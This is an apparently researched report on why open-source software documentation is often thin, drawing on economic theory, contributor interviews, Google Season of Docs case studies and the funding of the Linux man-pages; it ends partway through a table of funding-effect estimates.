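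A programmer who puts off writing a tutorial to fix a bug will probably have another bug to fix next month. The tutorial can be worth writing every month and still be put off each time for something else, even by a programmer who is generous and sincerely in favour of good documentation. The programmer may also be right to put it off. If the fix saved strangers 3,000 hours, it would be a better use of the time for everybody than the tutorial.

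This explanation suggests different remedies from the simple free-riding story. Appeals to generosity would help a little. Making the tutorial quicker to write would help more. For example, if it took 10 hours, a programmer with a w of 5 percent would choose it over the 20-hour fix, and would have 10 hours left. Finding an author who has no bugs to fix would also help, which is one argument for paying technical writers. Researchers could test the explanation by checking whether projects with few urgent bugs have better documentation than equally popular projects with long backlogs, provided that the maintainers are equally able to write it.

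### What a reputation rewards

Lerner and Tirole explain why people contribute more by career benefits than by altruism. The work gives a programmer immediate benefits, such as a repaired tool or some enjoyment, and may later bring rewards such as job offers, shares in a company, access to investors and the respect of other programmers. These later rewards all come from showing people how good you are, and Lerner and Tirole call them the signalling incentive.

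They expect the incentive to be strongest when the right audience can see the work, when effort strongly affects the result, and when the result reveals a lot about the author's talent. Open-source code does well on all of these. Outsiders can see who wrote each part, whether it works, how hard the problem was and whether the solution was clever. In a company that keeps its code secret, only colleagues can see that.

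The evidence that contributing to open source helps people's careers is suggestive rather than systematic. The founders of Sun, Netscape and Red Hat had made names for themselves in open source before they raised money, and companies such as IBM hired Apache contributors. These are success stories, and talented people might have done well anyway. *Computational Foundations* also notes that only 28 percent of contributors in one survey named a direct economic benefit, though someone who hopes to impress their peers wouldn't necessarily count that as economic.

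Lerner and Tirole expect weak signalling from work that helps less sophisticated users, such as making interfaces easy to use, providing technical support and keeping new versions compatible with old ones. They don't list documentation there, but elsewhere they mention an apparent lack of emphasis on it and on the same three kinds of work in some projects. Applying their theory to documentation is therefore a small inference.

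Documentation does seem to earn its writers less recognition than code. Many people may read a tutorial, but most are beginners, who can't offer its author a job or judge whether another programmer would admire it. Employers hiring a programmer learn less from a clear explanation than from a clever algorithm. A good explanation also makes its subject look easy, so readers may underestimate how hard it was to write. Status can even attract programmers to work that is of no use to anyone. Lerner and Tirole say that programmers made Linux run on Atari computers when nobody used Ataris any more.

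The argument depends on whom the writer wants to impress. For someone who hopes to work as a technical writer, a widely read guide to a popular project would be one of the best things to write. But most contributors are programmers, which is part of the reason open-source projects lack documentation. A project can also change what it gives credit for. According to Lerner and Tirole, Apache recognised all contributors, including those who only pointed out a problem, and a project could do the same for people who improve a page of documentation.

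*Some Simple Economics of Open Source* gives a reason to doubt that poor documentation did much harm at the time. The most widely used open-source programs then had expert users, such as the system administrators who installed Apache. Lerner and Tirole thought that these users accepted thin documentation in return for cheap software that they could modify. If so, projects were giving their users roughly what they wanted. This argument is weaker when beginners use open-source libraries, and it never applied to people who avoided the software because of its documentation.

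### Help that volunteers do give

Volunteers do a great deal of explaining, much of it in reply to questions. Karim Lakhani and Eric von Hippel studied the free help that Apache users gave one another. According to Lerner and Tirole's summary, people who helped often learned something themselves, so helping was usually little burden to them. Von Hippel and Georg von Krogh proposed a more general "private-collective" model of innovation, in which people spend their own time and money on something that anyone may use, because the work gives them benefits that free riders don't get, such as learning and enjoyment.

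Learning is an especially good reason to answer questions, since each question brings a new problem and takes minutes to answer. A tutorial for beginners covers what its author already knows, and the author may enjoy writing it less than solving someone else's problem.

A community can spend as much time answering a question as it would take to write a tutorial, and still have no tutorial. Suppose twenty experienced users each answer the same question a dozen times, at five minutes per reply. Together they spend 20 hours, but each spends only one, so none has much reason to spend 20 hours writing a page that would make the question unnecessary.

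Reciprocity encourages this as well. Athey and Ellison (2012) model open-source projects in which programmers who have used the software publish their own improvements to return the favour, and some users help others. Someone who asks a question can thank whoever answers it, but someone who reads a tutorial may never notice who wrote it.

Levine and Prietula's simulation may also be relevant. In it, open projects performed well when resources were rival, meaning that one person's use leaves less for others, or when everybody wanted the same thing, but they performed worse when both were true. Beginners tend to ask for the same help, and an hour an expert spends helping one of them is unavailable to the others, whereas any number of them can read a finished tutorial. If the simulation is a good guide, a project that relies on answering questions is worse off than one that has written the answers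 down.

Some volunteers do write documentation. According to *Peer Participation and Software*, the community around Mozilla's Firefox web browser answers questions on message boards and also writes and edits documentation for developers. The theory doesn't rule this out, because these volunteers are writing for their peers, and signalling should work better there than in a guide for people who have never programmed.

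### When documentation makes money

If authors get too little back from documentation, one solution is to sell it. Lerner and Tirole mention O'Reilly & Associates, a publisher that specialised in manuals for open-source programs. Readers pay for the writing through the price of the manual, and people who can't or won't pay go without.

O'Reilly hired Larry Wall, the creator of Perl, while the Perl Institute, which was founded to handle unglamorous work such as documentation, failed. Lerner and Tirole think the failure may have had more to do with the personalities involved than with Perl's prospects, so it is weak evidence about documentation. Still, Perl had an estimated million users, and a publisher could earn money by selling books to some of them.

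A company may also give documentation away because it sells something else. Lerner and Tirole describe firms that profit when a free program succeeds, as a maker of razor blades profits from free razors. Red Hat sold technical support and versions of Linux that were often much easier to install than the free ones. Such a company gains whenever a newcomer gets started, and a good guide is a cheap way to help, so it has a private reason to write the kind of page that individual volunteers neglect. The makers of Tailwind, a free tool for styling web pages, have relied on its documentation to bring in customers for their paid products.

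A firm that sells support doesn't always have a strong reason to write documentation. It wants customers to get started, but it may earn less if they never need help afterwards. Firms also free ride on each other, because when several sell services around the same program, a guide that one pays for helps its competitors' customers too. For this reason, Lerner and Tirole expect companies to keep limiting their spending on open-source projects unless they form a group and share the cost.

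A salary does not guarantee documentation either. An internal Microsoft document from 1998 on open source described pressures inside the company against sharing code. Lerner and Tirole report that some of the company's software groups left many features undocumented to avoid being broken up. A group was harder to reorganise if nobody else could understand its code. The groups who could write the documentation therefore had a reason not to, even though Microsoft would have benefited from it.

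A company that has good reason to write documentation will write the pages that bring in sales, so newcomers to a paid product are likely to find a polished introduction. It has much less reason to explain how an outsider could change the code, or to document a small library that its product depends on but its customers have never heard of.

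## What do contributors say keeps them from writing documentation?

Open-source contributors say they neglect documentation partly because they gain less from explaining code than from writing it, which is the economic argument. They also give reasons that have little to do with personal gain, such as doubts about their own writing and arguments over style. Geiger and colleagues collected the fullest account of both kinds of reason, from people who work on data-analysis libraries in languages such as Python and R.

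Their study began at the Docathon, a week-long event that a research institute at an American university held to get documentation written. Some people came to do specific jobs, such as describing undocumented features or building galleries of examples. Others came because documentation looked like an easy way into open source. Two of the four researchers had organised the event. The two ethnographers had come to watch how people collaborate in a short, intense burst, but they became more interested in the documentation itself.

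The 11 interviewees were the documentation event's two organisers, seven other participants and two contributors who had not taken part. All were current or former academic researchers, and most were men from North America or Europe. All had contributed some documentation by the time of the interview, so the sample includes nobody who refuses to write any. Two of the interviewees were also authors of the study, and they cared enough about documentation to run the event.

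### The paradox of documentation

Most interviewees enjoyed writing documentation much less than adding features or fixing bugs, which matches what two of the researchers, Holdgraf and Varoquaux, had found in a survey at a scientific computing conference. Interviewees described writing documentation as eating their vegetables or biting the bullet.

Several contributors also described what Geiger and colleagues call the "paradox of documentation", in which the people who know a project well enough to document it need the documentation least. One interviewee traced this to the open-source habit of working on whatever is bothering you. Fixing an annoying bug makes you happy, but "the docs don't help you at all", because you already know what is in them.

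This contributor is making the economists' point about private benefit, which is most accurate on the day the author writes the page. Another interviewee, a core developer on several projects, began writing more documentation after repeatedly finding that they no longer understood code they had written a couple of years earlier. Authors often need the documentation eventually, but by then they have forgotten much of what they would have put in it.

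Writing documentation can also benefit authors sooner, by leading them to improve their code. *Creating and Evolving Developer Documentation* (Dagenais and Robillard, 2010) reports interviews with 12 contributors, many of them founders or core maintainers. Four found that they improved their code while documenting it, because explaining how to do a common task made them notice how awkward it was. One called this "embarrassment-driven development". Two others thought the benefit was small, since reviewers or automated tests would catch most of the same problems. Only writers who can change the code get this benefit.

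Even a moderate benefit of this kind could change what a programmer does. The programmer choosing between a 20-hour bug fix and a 20-hour tutorial, for example, had to value a stranger's hour at more than 5.8 percent of their own to prefer the tutorial. If writing the tutorial also exposed a design flaw and so saved them 15 hours later, that threshold would fall to 2.8 percent (14/500).

Differences in what people know cause a similar problem to differences in what they need. A core developer told Geiger and colleagues that newcomers notice what the documentation leaves out but don't know how the parts of a library fit together. Once they have learned that, they stop seeing what a newcomer needs. Dagenais and Robillard found signs of this in the history of 19 documents from ten projects. Of 195 revisions that made a passage clearer, 102 spelled out something the author had left implicit,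 such as an extra step in a tutorial. Experts need confused readers to point out these gaps, because paying experts more would not make them notice what is missing.

### Why most of them write it anyway

Most of the interviewees wrote documentation without anyone paying or forcing them. Geiger and colleagues described the interviewees' motives using a scale from the psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci, which runs from purely external to purely internal.

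| Motive | Someone writes documentation because... |
|---|---|
| Rewards | somebody pays them to |
| Regulation | the project's rules require it |
| Introjection | they want thanks, or would feel guilty otherwise |
| Identification | the project needs it, though they don't enjoy the work |
| Integration | they think it right, and feel satisfied when they finish |
| Enjoyment | they find the writing fun or creative |

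Two of the 11 enjoyed writing documentation as much as writing code. Both had very good English and a lot of experience with other kinds of writing, and both thought they were unusual. A few others disliked the process but found it satisfying to finish. One of them thought documentation, along with other support work such as releasing stable versions, gave the best "return on investment" for their time.

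People's motivation to write documentation also depended on whether their project required it, whether the project had money to pay for it, how responsible contributors felt towards users, and how much other contributors valued the work. Some projects refuse a new feature until its author has documented it, usually with a reference page. Some interviewees guessed that certain projects would get the documentation overhaul they needed only if somebody paid for it.

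Responsibility to users can give an author a selfish reason to write. One interviewee used to answer each email about their software with a short explanation, but after about the fifth they put up a web page instead. Interviewees described specialised libraries with a single regular contributor, who receives every question, including those a page would have answered. If a reply takes 20 minutes and the page takes two hours, writing the page has made up for the time it took once it has prevented six emails. In a large project many people share the questions, so none of them saves much time by writing the page. A small project may therefore give its maintainer a stronger reason to write than a popular one does, even though the popular one has far more readers.

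### Thanks, credit and status

Many interviewees who regularly documented larger libraries felt that they got less appreciation for it than for features and bug fixes. Other contributors saw documentation as less important and less technical, and often put off documenting a new feature to work on tasks they considered more urgent. One interviewee, however, had received "way more positive responses" for documentation than for code, and thought that people were especially grateful for it because they disliked writing it themselves.

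Both accounts may be accurate. Geiger and colleagues suspect that attitudes vary between communities. Thanks also don't necessarily bring status, since maintainers can warmly thank whoever fixed the tutorial and still choose the next maintainer from the people who wrote the hardest code.

Documentation isn't the only open-source work that goes without credit. *Invisible Labor in Open Source Software Ecosystems* (Meluso, Casari and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 142 people, which covered every kind of open-source task and measured how much of their work others could see and how much earned them anything. By the respondents' own estimates, half of it earned them nothing, not even credit. The answers depended partly on framing, since people prompted to think about visible work rated their own as more visible than people prompted to think about invisible work did. If half of all open-source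 work goes unrewarded and people do it anyway, low credit can explain thin documentation only if documentation gets even less credit than other work, or if people need more credit to do something they don't enjoy.

One interviewee worried that low-status work tends to end up with women and didn't want this to happen with documentation. Geiger and colleagues did not set out to test whether it does. A review of earlier research, *Women's Participation in Open Source Software* (2021), reports that 45 percent of 226 women who answered a 2013 survey did work other than coding. To tell whether women do more of the documentation, we would also need a figure for men and one for documentation alone. The comparison would have to allow for experience too, because projects often suggest documentation to beginners, and women in another survey in the review had an average of six years' experience in programming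 and IT, against nine for men. Women might therefore be more likely than men to write documentation even if projects treated men and women with the same experience alike. But if a project never moved its beginners on to other work, women would still be left with more of the low-status jobs.

### Obstacles that have little to do with incentives

Some people want to write documentation but find it hard. One Docathon organiser thought few people enjoy the work partly because few have learned to do it well. Interviewees also said that writing documentation takes much more English than writing code, or even than discussing things informally with other contributors, and many programmers are not native speakers.

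Seven of the contributors whom Dagenais and Robillard interviewed also said that introductory guides needed strong writing skills, and four called reference pages the easiest kind of documentation to write. When working with a weaker writer, one of them wrote the introductory guide and left the reference pages to the colleague. In some projects, newcomers had formed a documentation team because the original programmers preferred coding or doubted their own writing ability.

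Tools are another obstacle. A person who wants to improve one paragraph may have to learn a markup language and then go through the same pull-request process as someone changing code. Formats for reference pages also differ, so the same description of a function's inputs looks different in numpydoc than in Google's format. In *Conquering documentation challenges on a massive project*, Tom Caswell, a developer of the Python charting library Matplotlib, describes an effort over a couple of years to move from the project's own format to numpydoc. Markup also causes mistakes. In the documents Dagenais and Robillard studied, markup errors accounted for 55 percent of the revisions to the manual of Eclipse, a programming tool whose contributors wrote its pages in HTML. The figure was 11 percent for Django, a web framework that used a different documentation tool.

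Letting anyone edit documentation easily saves time for the people who edit, but maintainers then have to spend more time checking their changes. Four of the 12 contributors had started with a public wiki, which anyone can edit, and all four had moved to something more controlled. Spam made up almost a quarter of the revisions to a Firefox tutorial on a wiki.

Reviewers also have no agreed way to judge a tutorial. They can run tests on code, but they can argue indefinitely about how much a tutorial should assume, whether it may include a joke, or which tense to use. Programmers call this bikeshedding, a long debate over trivial matters on which everyone has an opinion. One newcomer at the Docathon was frustrated when developers blocked a change because they thought the text read "more like an opinion". Others waited days for approval of changes they had expected nobody to question. Reference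 pages cause fewer arguments because their format is fixed. They also need no personal voice, so one interviewee was happy to leave them to volunteers. But the interviewee who had received so much thanks found documentation easier to get accepted than code in some projects.

### People who write tutorials on their own

Many people explain software without being asked, on their own blogs and video channels. Arya, Guo and Robillard (2024) interviewed 26 of them for *The Software Documentor Mindset*. They found nearly all of them through tutorials on GitHub, videos on YouTube, and Write the Docs, an online community for people interested in documentation.

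Half of the 26 used what they wrote as a portfolio for employers or clients. Eight said that explaining a subject helped them understand it, and nine mentioned money, although it didn't always meet their expectations. Several were mainly taking notes for themselves. One had spent three hours solving a problem, then spent another three hours rediscovering the answer when it came up again a month later. Another said they hated writing but did it anyway because they forget things. Two had struggled with programming and found that explaining it suited them better.

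These motives weaken the idea that explaining is a poor way to show off one's ability. It may work better in a blog post, which has its author's name at the top, than in a project's official documentation, where a page is often the work of many people. A blogger also has no reviewers to satisfy. A companion paper, *Why People Contribute Software Documentation* (2024), distinguishes the tutorials studied from official reference documentation, so the findings don't show what would persuade someone to write for a project. They do suggest that some of the people a project needs are already writing, but prefer to do it elsewhere.

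Readers still can't rely on these volunteers to cover everything. Twenty-one of them chose subjects from their own experience and 15 followed their interests, while only seven picked a subject because the existing documentation was poor or missing. One found software testing dull, so never wrote about it. They can also stop whenever they like, so nobody is responsible for correcting a tutorial when the software changes.

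Arya and colleagues recruited only people who had published at least three times and had published recently. This excluded people who had tried writing and given up, who would know the most about what stops others.

### What each explanation predicts

The interviews contain four explanations for thin documentation. Each makes different predictions about where documentation should be worst and what would improve it.

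| Explanation | Where documentation should be worst | Who fails to write it | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free riding | Beginners' tutorials, which their authors don't need | Able people who are busy with their own problems | Pay, rules, or fewer questions to answer |
| Low credit | Projects that admire only code | Able people who want recognition | Named authorship, a path to becoming a maintainer |
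| Scarce skill | Tutorials, especially where few contributors write English well | Willing people who doubt their writing | Training, editors, professional writers |
| Missing standards | Any page without a fixed format | Willing and able people who get stuck in review | Templates, style guides, named reviewers |

NumPy's reference pages are in much better shape than its tutorials. Free riding, scarce skill and missing standards all predict this gap, so it doesn't show which matters most. Low credit fits less well, because more people notice a good tutorial than a good reference page, so contributors who wanted recognition should prefer to write tutorials. This is only weak evidence against low credit, since NumPy's rule about new functions could also produce the gap.

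When a project won't accept a feature without documentation, programmers generally manage to write it. So the main obstacle to writing reference pages is probably that people would rather do something else, not that they can't write. We can't conclude the same about tutorials, which need more judgement and more prose.

Skill and enjoyment are also hard to separate. The two interviewees who enjoyed documentation were experienced writers, but they may have become good at writing because they enjoyed it. Low credit could also limit skill by giving people little reason to practise. An interviewee who says "I'm not good at this" might lack skill, enjoyment or credit, or might think it more polite than saying "I would rather code".

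Interviews with 11 people show that each explanation has exceptions. Some people enjoy the work, some get plenty of thanks for it, and some who dislike it do it regularly. But 11 people are too few to show how common any of this is. Two of them enjoyed writing documentation, which even in a random sample would be compatible with a true share anywhere between about 2 and 52 percent. These interviewees were mostly people who had chosen to spend a week on documentation, and they belonged to one community, whose members work on many of the same projects. Dagenais and Robillard found similar problems of motivation and confidence in a wider range of projects, so these problems are probably not limited to data analysis. But the contributors they interviewed had all written documentation too, and only 12 of the 49 they invited agreed to talk.

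Researchers could learn more about why documentation is missing by checking a project's records than by doing further interviews. If people don't write because they gain too little, most missing pages will never have been started. If reviewers' disagreements are the problem, researchers should find many abandoned pull requests for documentation, and more of them for tutorials than for reference pages.

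A grant that pays for a professional writer would be another test, but it would supply both a private benefit and a skill, so if good pages appeared, we couldn't tell which had been missing. If the writer finished the pages but nobody reviewed them for months, the cause would more likely be a lack of standards, or of maintainers with time to read them.

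## What happened when open-source projects were given money for technical writers?

Google Season of Docs funded technical writers for more than 130 open-source projects between 2019 and 2024. Most of the projects got new or better-organised pages, and most said they were pleased, but very few measured whether readers benefited. Projects that struggled often lacked something the grant didn't pay for, such as maintainers with time to direct the writer and check the work.

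### How Season of Docs worked

InfoQ's *Google Launches Season of Docs* (2019) reports that GitHub's 2017 survey prompted the programme. It also reports Google's view that projects lack good documentation because it is hard to create, which is closer to the scarce-skill explanation than to free riding.

In the first two years, writers applied to Google, which matched them with projects and paid them a stipend. The projects supplied mentors. Google asked the participants whether they were satisfied but didn't measure what happened to the documentation.

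OSGeo, an umbrella organisation for around 50 mapping-software projects, was one of the first participants. Cameron Shorter, who mentored its two writers, reported in Google's *Insights from mixing writers with open source* (2020) that the projects said they urgently needed help but found it hard to say what needed fixing. OSGeo had a thorough process for judging whether software was mature but nothing similar for documentation, so its members started the Good Docs Project to write templates and instructions.

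OSGeo also looked closely at QGIS, one of its most successful projects. QGIS was short of technical writers, but its bigger problems were that it made poor use of people who offered to help, had no clear direction for its documentation, and struggled to keep up with software that changed quickly. A writer who stays for a few months can't do much about these.

From 2021, Google gave the money to the projects instead, and they hired their own writers. Each project applied with a proposal, a budget and a way of measuring success. Those that Google accepted received between $5,000 and $15,000, with 40 percent paid when they hired a writer and the rest after they submitted a final evaluation and a case study. Google also sent them three follow-up surveys over the next year.

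The second payment gave projects a good reason to finish their case studies, but it didn't depend on the quality of the documentation. According to Google's *Frequently asked questions (FAQ)*, projects didn't even have to use what the writer produced. This was probably sensible, because projects that were paid only if they succeeded would have had a strong reason to claim success. But it means that a finished grant isn't evidence of useful documentation.

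### What the projects bought

Google published a report on the 2021 grants and another on those of 2022.

| | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 82 | 67 |
| Accepted | 30 | 31 |
| Submitted a case study | 30 | 30 |
| Average budget | $10,200 | $11,679 |
| Median budget | $10,000 | $12,150 |
| Most common kind of documentation | Tutorials | How-to guides |
| Satisfied with the programme | 93% | 93% |

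Projects mostly spent the money on documentation that volunteers tend to neglect. Half of the 2021 projects produced tutorials or how-to guides, and more than half said their existing documentation was lacking, disorganised or outdated. Most wanted to spare maintainers from answering questions, attract more users and contributors, or both. Maintainers evidently expected these pages to benefit them, but not by enough to have written them already.

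Writers were easier to find than the scarce-skill explanation suggests. More than 190 put their names forward in 2022, and the 31 projects hired 58 of them. If the average budget covers all 31 projects, they had about $6,200 per writer before other expenses. AsyncAPI's *Season of Docs 2022* describes a project that hired six writers for $10,000, or less than $1,700 each, for work spread over more than half a year. People who accept such terms probably want experience as well as money, and one of Google's aims was to give writers experience of open source.

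Project administrators told Google that recruiting, hiring and paying writers was the hardest part of the 2021 programme. Most had little or no experience of hiring technical writers. A project whose members are all programmers may have trouble telling a good writer from a bad one, even with plenty of applicants. Some of the apparent shortage of skilled writers may therefore be due to projects' difficulty in identifying them.

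### Did the documentation help anyone?

Each project chose its own measures of success. The 2021 projects mostly hoped for fewer questions and problem reports, more visitors to their documentation, and more people taking part. When they wrote their case studies, most didn't yet have enough data to tell whether they had met their targets.

By November 2022, 25 of the 30 projects funded that year had answered Google's later surveys. Eighteen of them said they had met their original targets, which is 72 percent of the projects that replied and 60 percent of those funded. Five said they had met revised targets, and two said it was too soon to tell. Some projects may have had good reasons to revise their targets, but a target is much easier to meet if it can be changed after the work is finished.

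The best-known figures come from 2022. Vicente and McKean reported that 30 projects finished, 93 percent had a positive experience and 90 percent felt their documentation project was successful. The projects rated themselves, usually before they had any data on readers. They also had reason to give high ratings, since Google had just given them money and might do so again. More than half of that year's projects had applied before. The 90 percent figure mostly shows that maintainers, who need the new pages least, liked them.

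Some projects did report changes in readers' behaviour, and McKean collected several of these reports in her talk on the programme. Casbin, which makes software for controlling who may do what in a system, reported that daily visits almost doubled after it released its new documentation, and that the share of visitors who left immediately fell by about 30 percent. Oppia reported that in one month a link to its wiki could answer 95 percent of developers' questions about how its code was organised. These results are encouraging, but Casbin didn't compare itself with a similar project that had no grant, and there is no earlier figure to compare with Oppia's.

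ExpressLRS shows how misleading such measures can be. It makes radio links for remote-controlled drones, and it received a grant in 2022 because its new users were struggling to set up their equipment. ExpressLRS's *Google Season of Docs* sets out a budget of $14,500, including $2,000 for hardware. The developers wanted a writer who had never flown a drone, because a newcomer would notice what the documentation left out. Then the defence ministry of the writer's country confiscated the equipment. The writer still made useful corrections on technical topics, but couldn't do much for beginners without anything to fly. The developers wrote that they could not call the project a success.

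During the same months, ExpressLRS's Facebook group grew 48 percent, from 8,400 members to 12,400, and its chat server grew 60 percent, from 8,100 to 13,000. The developers said they had no evidence connecting this growth with the documentation, though judged by number of users, the grant would have had one of the best results in the programme. ExpressLRS was still one of the 30 projects that finished successfully in 2022, because Google counted a project as successful once it had submitted a case study.

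### Why one grant worked better than another

Catalyst Cooperative had a more ordinary failure. It maintains PUDL, which turns US government data on the energy sector into a database for researchers. In 2024 it spent $8,500 on 160 hours of a writer's time to reorganise its documentation around different kinds of user. Sharpe reports in *Catalyst Cooperative 2024 Google Season of Docs Case Study* that 30 percent of the work was completed. The writer finished planning where information should go, but nobody restructured the pages, and most of the visible changes were small fixes to links and descriptions.

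Sharpe gave three reasons. Catalyst didn't have the money to supervise the writer properly, and its staff couldn't find time to review all the small changes. The writer knew too little about the energy sector to say how to reorganise the documentation, even after spending almost half the time exploring it. Catalyst also changed its mind about some of its tools partway through, so it abandoned some of the planned work. It cut the project short, partly because managing the writer took so long.

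Sharpe also suspected that the instructions were part of the problem. Catalyst had given the writer a spreadsheet of specific tasks, which may have encouraged small corrections when Catalyst wanted a new structure.

SymPy, a Python library for algebra and other symbolic mathematics, had a much better result in 2022. The second most common search that led people to its documentation was "sympy solve", and it usually took them to a long, technical reference page. According to SymPy's *Season of Docs 2022 Case Study*, the project spent $15,000 on guides to solving different kinds of mathematical problem. It planned 15 pages but cut them to nine, partly because some topics overlapped and partly because 15 were too many for one person to write or for the community to review. The writer worked 300 hours, so each page took about 33 hours and cost about $1,700.

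SymPy called the project very successful before it could measure the change in search traffic. It may well have been right. If each reader saves ten minutes, 1,800 readers would together save the 300 hours the writer spent on the guides. If reviewers spent another 100 hours, which is only a guess, it would take 2,400 readers. SymPy didn't report how many people had read the guides, but they are one of the main things people come to its site to find, so that number doesn't seem hard to reach.

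The two grants paid almost the same hourly rate, about $53 at Catalyst and $50 at SymPy, so pay probably doesn't explain the difference. SymPy's writer, Jeremy Monat, had already contributed to its documentation four times, and a maintainer, Aaron Meurer, had approached him about the job. Meurer had mentored the project's Season of Docs writers for three years. According to SymPy's *Season of Docs 2022 Organization Application*, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a charitable foundation, was also paying Meurer to work half-time on improving other parts of the documentation. That money wasn't for mentoring, but a maintainer with a half-time job on a project can probably find time for a writer more easily than one who works on it in the evenings. Catalyst relied on a small stipend to cover its staff's reviewing.

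Two cases can't show which of these differences mattered most, but review was slow in both. SymPy advised other projects to expect at least a month for a fairly long page to go from draft to acceptance, and told writers to keep several pages under review at once. Participants in 2022 told Google that reviewing documentation takes at least as long as reviewing code. A contributor to the Julia programming language, quoted by McKean, attributed this partly to the lack of automated tests.

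A grant for a writer can therefore worsen a shortage of maintainers' time, at least at first. Suppose a maintainer has four spare hours a week, and each page takes a writer 30 hours to draft and a maintainer ten hours to explain, review and correct. A full-time writer can draft more than one page a week, but the maintainer can handle only two pages in five weeks. Hiring another writer would just add to the pages waiting for the maintainer. The project would get more documentation by spending some of the grant on more of the maintainer's time.

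Much of the projects' advice on hiring follows from this. They told Google that projects should allow more time than expected to teach a writer how the project works, and should agree on deliverables and payments at the start. In 2022 they recommended judging candidates by a short live exercise rather than by CVs, and adding a separate research stage if much about the project was still unknown. They valued communication skills more than knowledge of a project's tools, but also suggested asking candidates how they would learn the subject.

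ExpressLRS and Catalyst had opposite plans for how much the writer should already know, and both regretted them to some extent. ExpressLRS chose a newcomer and later thought that someone interested in the hobby might have kept to the timetable better. Catalyst wished it had hired someone who knew about energy. A beginner can help find the gaps in an installation guide, but Catalyst wanted someone to decide how a lot of specialised material should fit together, and few people can do that after a couple of months.

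### After the writer left

Software keeps changing after a grant ends, and pages that nobody updates gradually become inaccurate, a problem known as documentation drift. Of the 24 projects from 2021 that told Google about their writers a year later, 18 were still in touch with them, either as contributors or as people who could answer questions. Only four were paying them, so most of these relationships had become voluntary. A project that relies on volunteers again may neglect the same pages as before.

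SymPy had so much documentation that it was hard to navigate, including about 240,000 lines of reference text inside the code. In 2021 the project spent $10,000 on a writer, Joannah Nanjekye, who reorganised the documentation into tutorials, how-to guides, explanations and reference pages. Her pages lasted, but according to SymPy's *Season of Docs 2021 Case Study*, the project never ran the user surveys it had planned for before and after the change. It also left a new visual design and a section on internal code unfinished.

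Two years later the writer's new structure was still in place. Meurer (2023), in *Improving SymPy's Documentation*, described how the project had since grouped dozens of reference pages into eight categories, chosen a new design with the help of a survey, rewritten its guide for contributors, and added a glossary and guides to common mistakes. Most of this happened under a two-year grant from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, which paid a maintainer to build on the writer's structure and also funded work on the speed of the code.

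During those two years, SymPy also removed a feature that let readers run the documentation's examples inside the page, because it was too much work to maintain. A donor can pay for a feature like that once, but the project then has to maintain it for as long as readers rely on it.

Short grants for code can have the same weakness. *A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding* (Osborne, Sharratt and colleagues, 2024) cites an evaluation of Germany's Prototype Fund, which had supported 293 projects. About two-thirds finished a working prototype during their funding, and roughly 60 percent continued development afterwards, but more than half had trouble finding money to expand.

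### Paying someone to maintain documentation

Programmers everywhere rely on the Linux man-pages, a collection of reference pages mostly on the functions that programs use to request services from the operating system. Alejandro Colomar became involved because he needed the information himself. While writing software to control robotic arms at university, he found an undocumented feature for timing messages to the nanosecond. He worked out how to use it by reading the source code, then added a paragraph to the manual. In Google's *Documenting the manual* (2026), he says he couldn't program without correct documentation, so he tries to fix the mistakes he finds.

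Colomar maintained the Linux man pages for four years without pay. On 6 September 2024 he told other developers that he could no longer afford to, and that he was stopping indefinitely unless a company would sponsor him (Colomar, 2024, *Linux man-pages project maintenance*). Small companies offered what they could, which Colomar said surprised him, and within two months several companies had agreed to fund a one-year contract through the Linux Foundation. He started again on 1 November, according to LWN's *Funding restored for man-page maintenance* (2024). When he announced the next release, he thanked five sponsors, including Google, Meta and Red Hat (Colomar, 2025, *man-pages-6.10 released*).

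This looks a lot like a volunteer's dilemma among companies. Each benefited from the manual, but none had a reason to pay for it while Colomar worked on it for free. Once he stopped, they stood to lose by waiting for someone else to pay. The Linux Foundation then gave them a way to share the cost, the kind of arrangement Lerner and Tirole thought companies would need.

The arrangement is less secure than a salary. Colomar was negotiating with sponsors again a year later (Colomar, 2025, *man-pages-6.16 released*). Google, Meta and the trading firm Hudson River Trading renewed for a second year, according to *Celebrating the Second Year of Linux Man-Pages Maintenance Sponsorship*. Most maintainers probably couldn't get money this way, because Colomar looked after some of the most widely used documentation in computing. If the only maintainer of a small library announced that they were stopping,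 its users might switch to another library.

### The end of Season of Docs

Google continued to sponsor Colomar, but it closed Season of Docs on 1 May 2025. Google (2025) gave no reason. The closure was somewhat surprising, since Google (2024) had told readers the previous December to watch for news of a 2025 programme. The programme had already shrunk from about 30 projects a year in 2021 and 2022 to 11 in 2024. Those 11 grants can't have cost more than $165,000 altogether, so their cost is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

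Google kept the 84 case studies from the grant years online. It also hired Daniel Beck and Erin Kissane to turn the programme's reports into something that busy maintainers might read. The result was a guide called the Docs Advisor and a set of thirteen "documentation project archetypes", which Google published later in May. Each archetype describes a common type of project, the problems it can solve and the people it needs. The types include auditing existing documentation, moving it to a new system, writing new pages, revising old ones and adopting better tools.

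The archetypes could help projects like OSGeo's, which in 2019 knew that they wanted a writer but not what to ask for. A maintainer who sees that a project needs an audit, for instance, can avoid hiring someone to write tutorials that duplicate existing ones. But the archetypes come largely from projects' own accounts, and most projects never found out whether the new pages helped readers. The archetypes are good evidence of how documentation projects go wrong, but much weaker evidence of which kinds of documentation are worth paying for.

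### What a comparison with unfunded projects can show

Some evaluations of open-source funding do use a control group. *Measuring the Invisible* (Domenech Burin, 2026) estimated the effect of contracts from Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund, which start at €50,000. Domenech Burin is a data scientist at the agency that runs the fund. She compared the 12 repositories of four funded projects with 62 unfunded repositories. The funded projects included the data-transfer tool curl and the main collection of Python packages.

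The difficulty is that nobody can observe what a funded project would have done without the money. Domenech Burin estimated it in three steps.

1. Find unfunded repositories that are similar in importance, judged by how much other software depends on them and how popular they are.
2. Use the unfunded repositories to estimate the trends that affect many projects at once, and work out from each funded repository's history how strongly it followed each trend before it got the money.
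3. Project those trends forward to predict the funded repository's activity without the money, and subtract the prediction from what happened.

The table gives her estimates, converted from logarithms to percentages. The p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least that far from zero if the funding had no effect.

| Measure | Estimated change | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| New issues | +249% | 0.0001 |
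| Accepted pull requests | +176% | 0.04 |
| Commits (recorded changes to the code) | +144% | 0.006 |
| New pull requests | +138% | 0.04 |
| Closed issues | +127% | 0.16 |
| Contributors | +3% | 0.93 |
| Releases | −48% | 0.06 |

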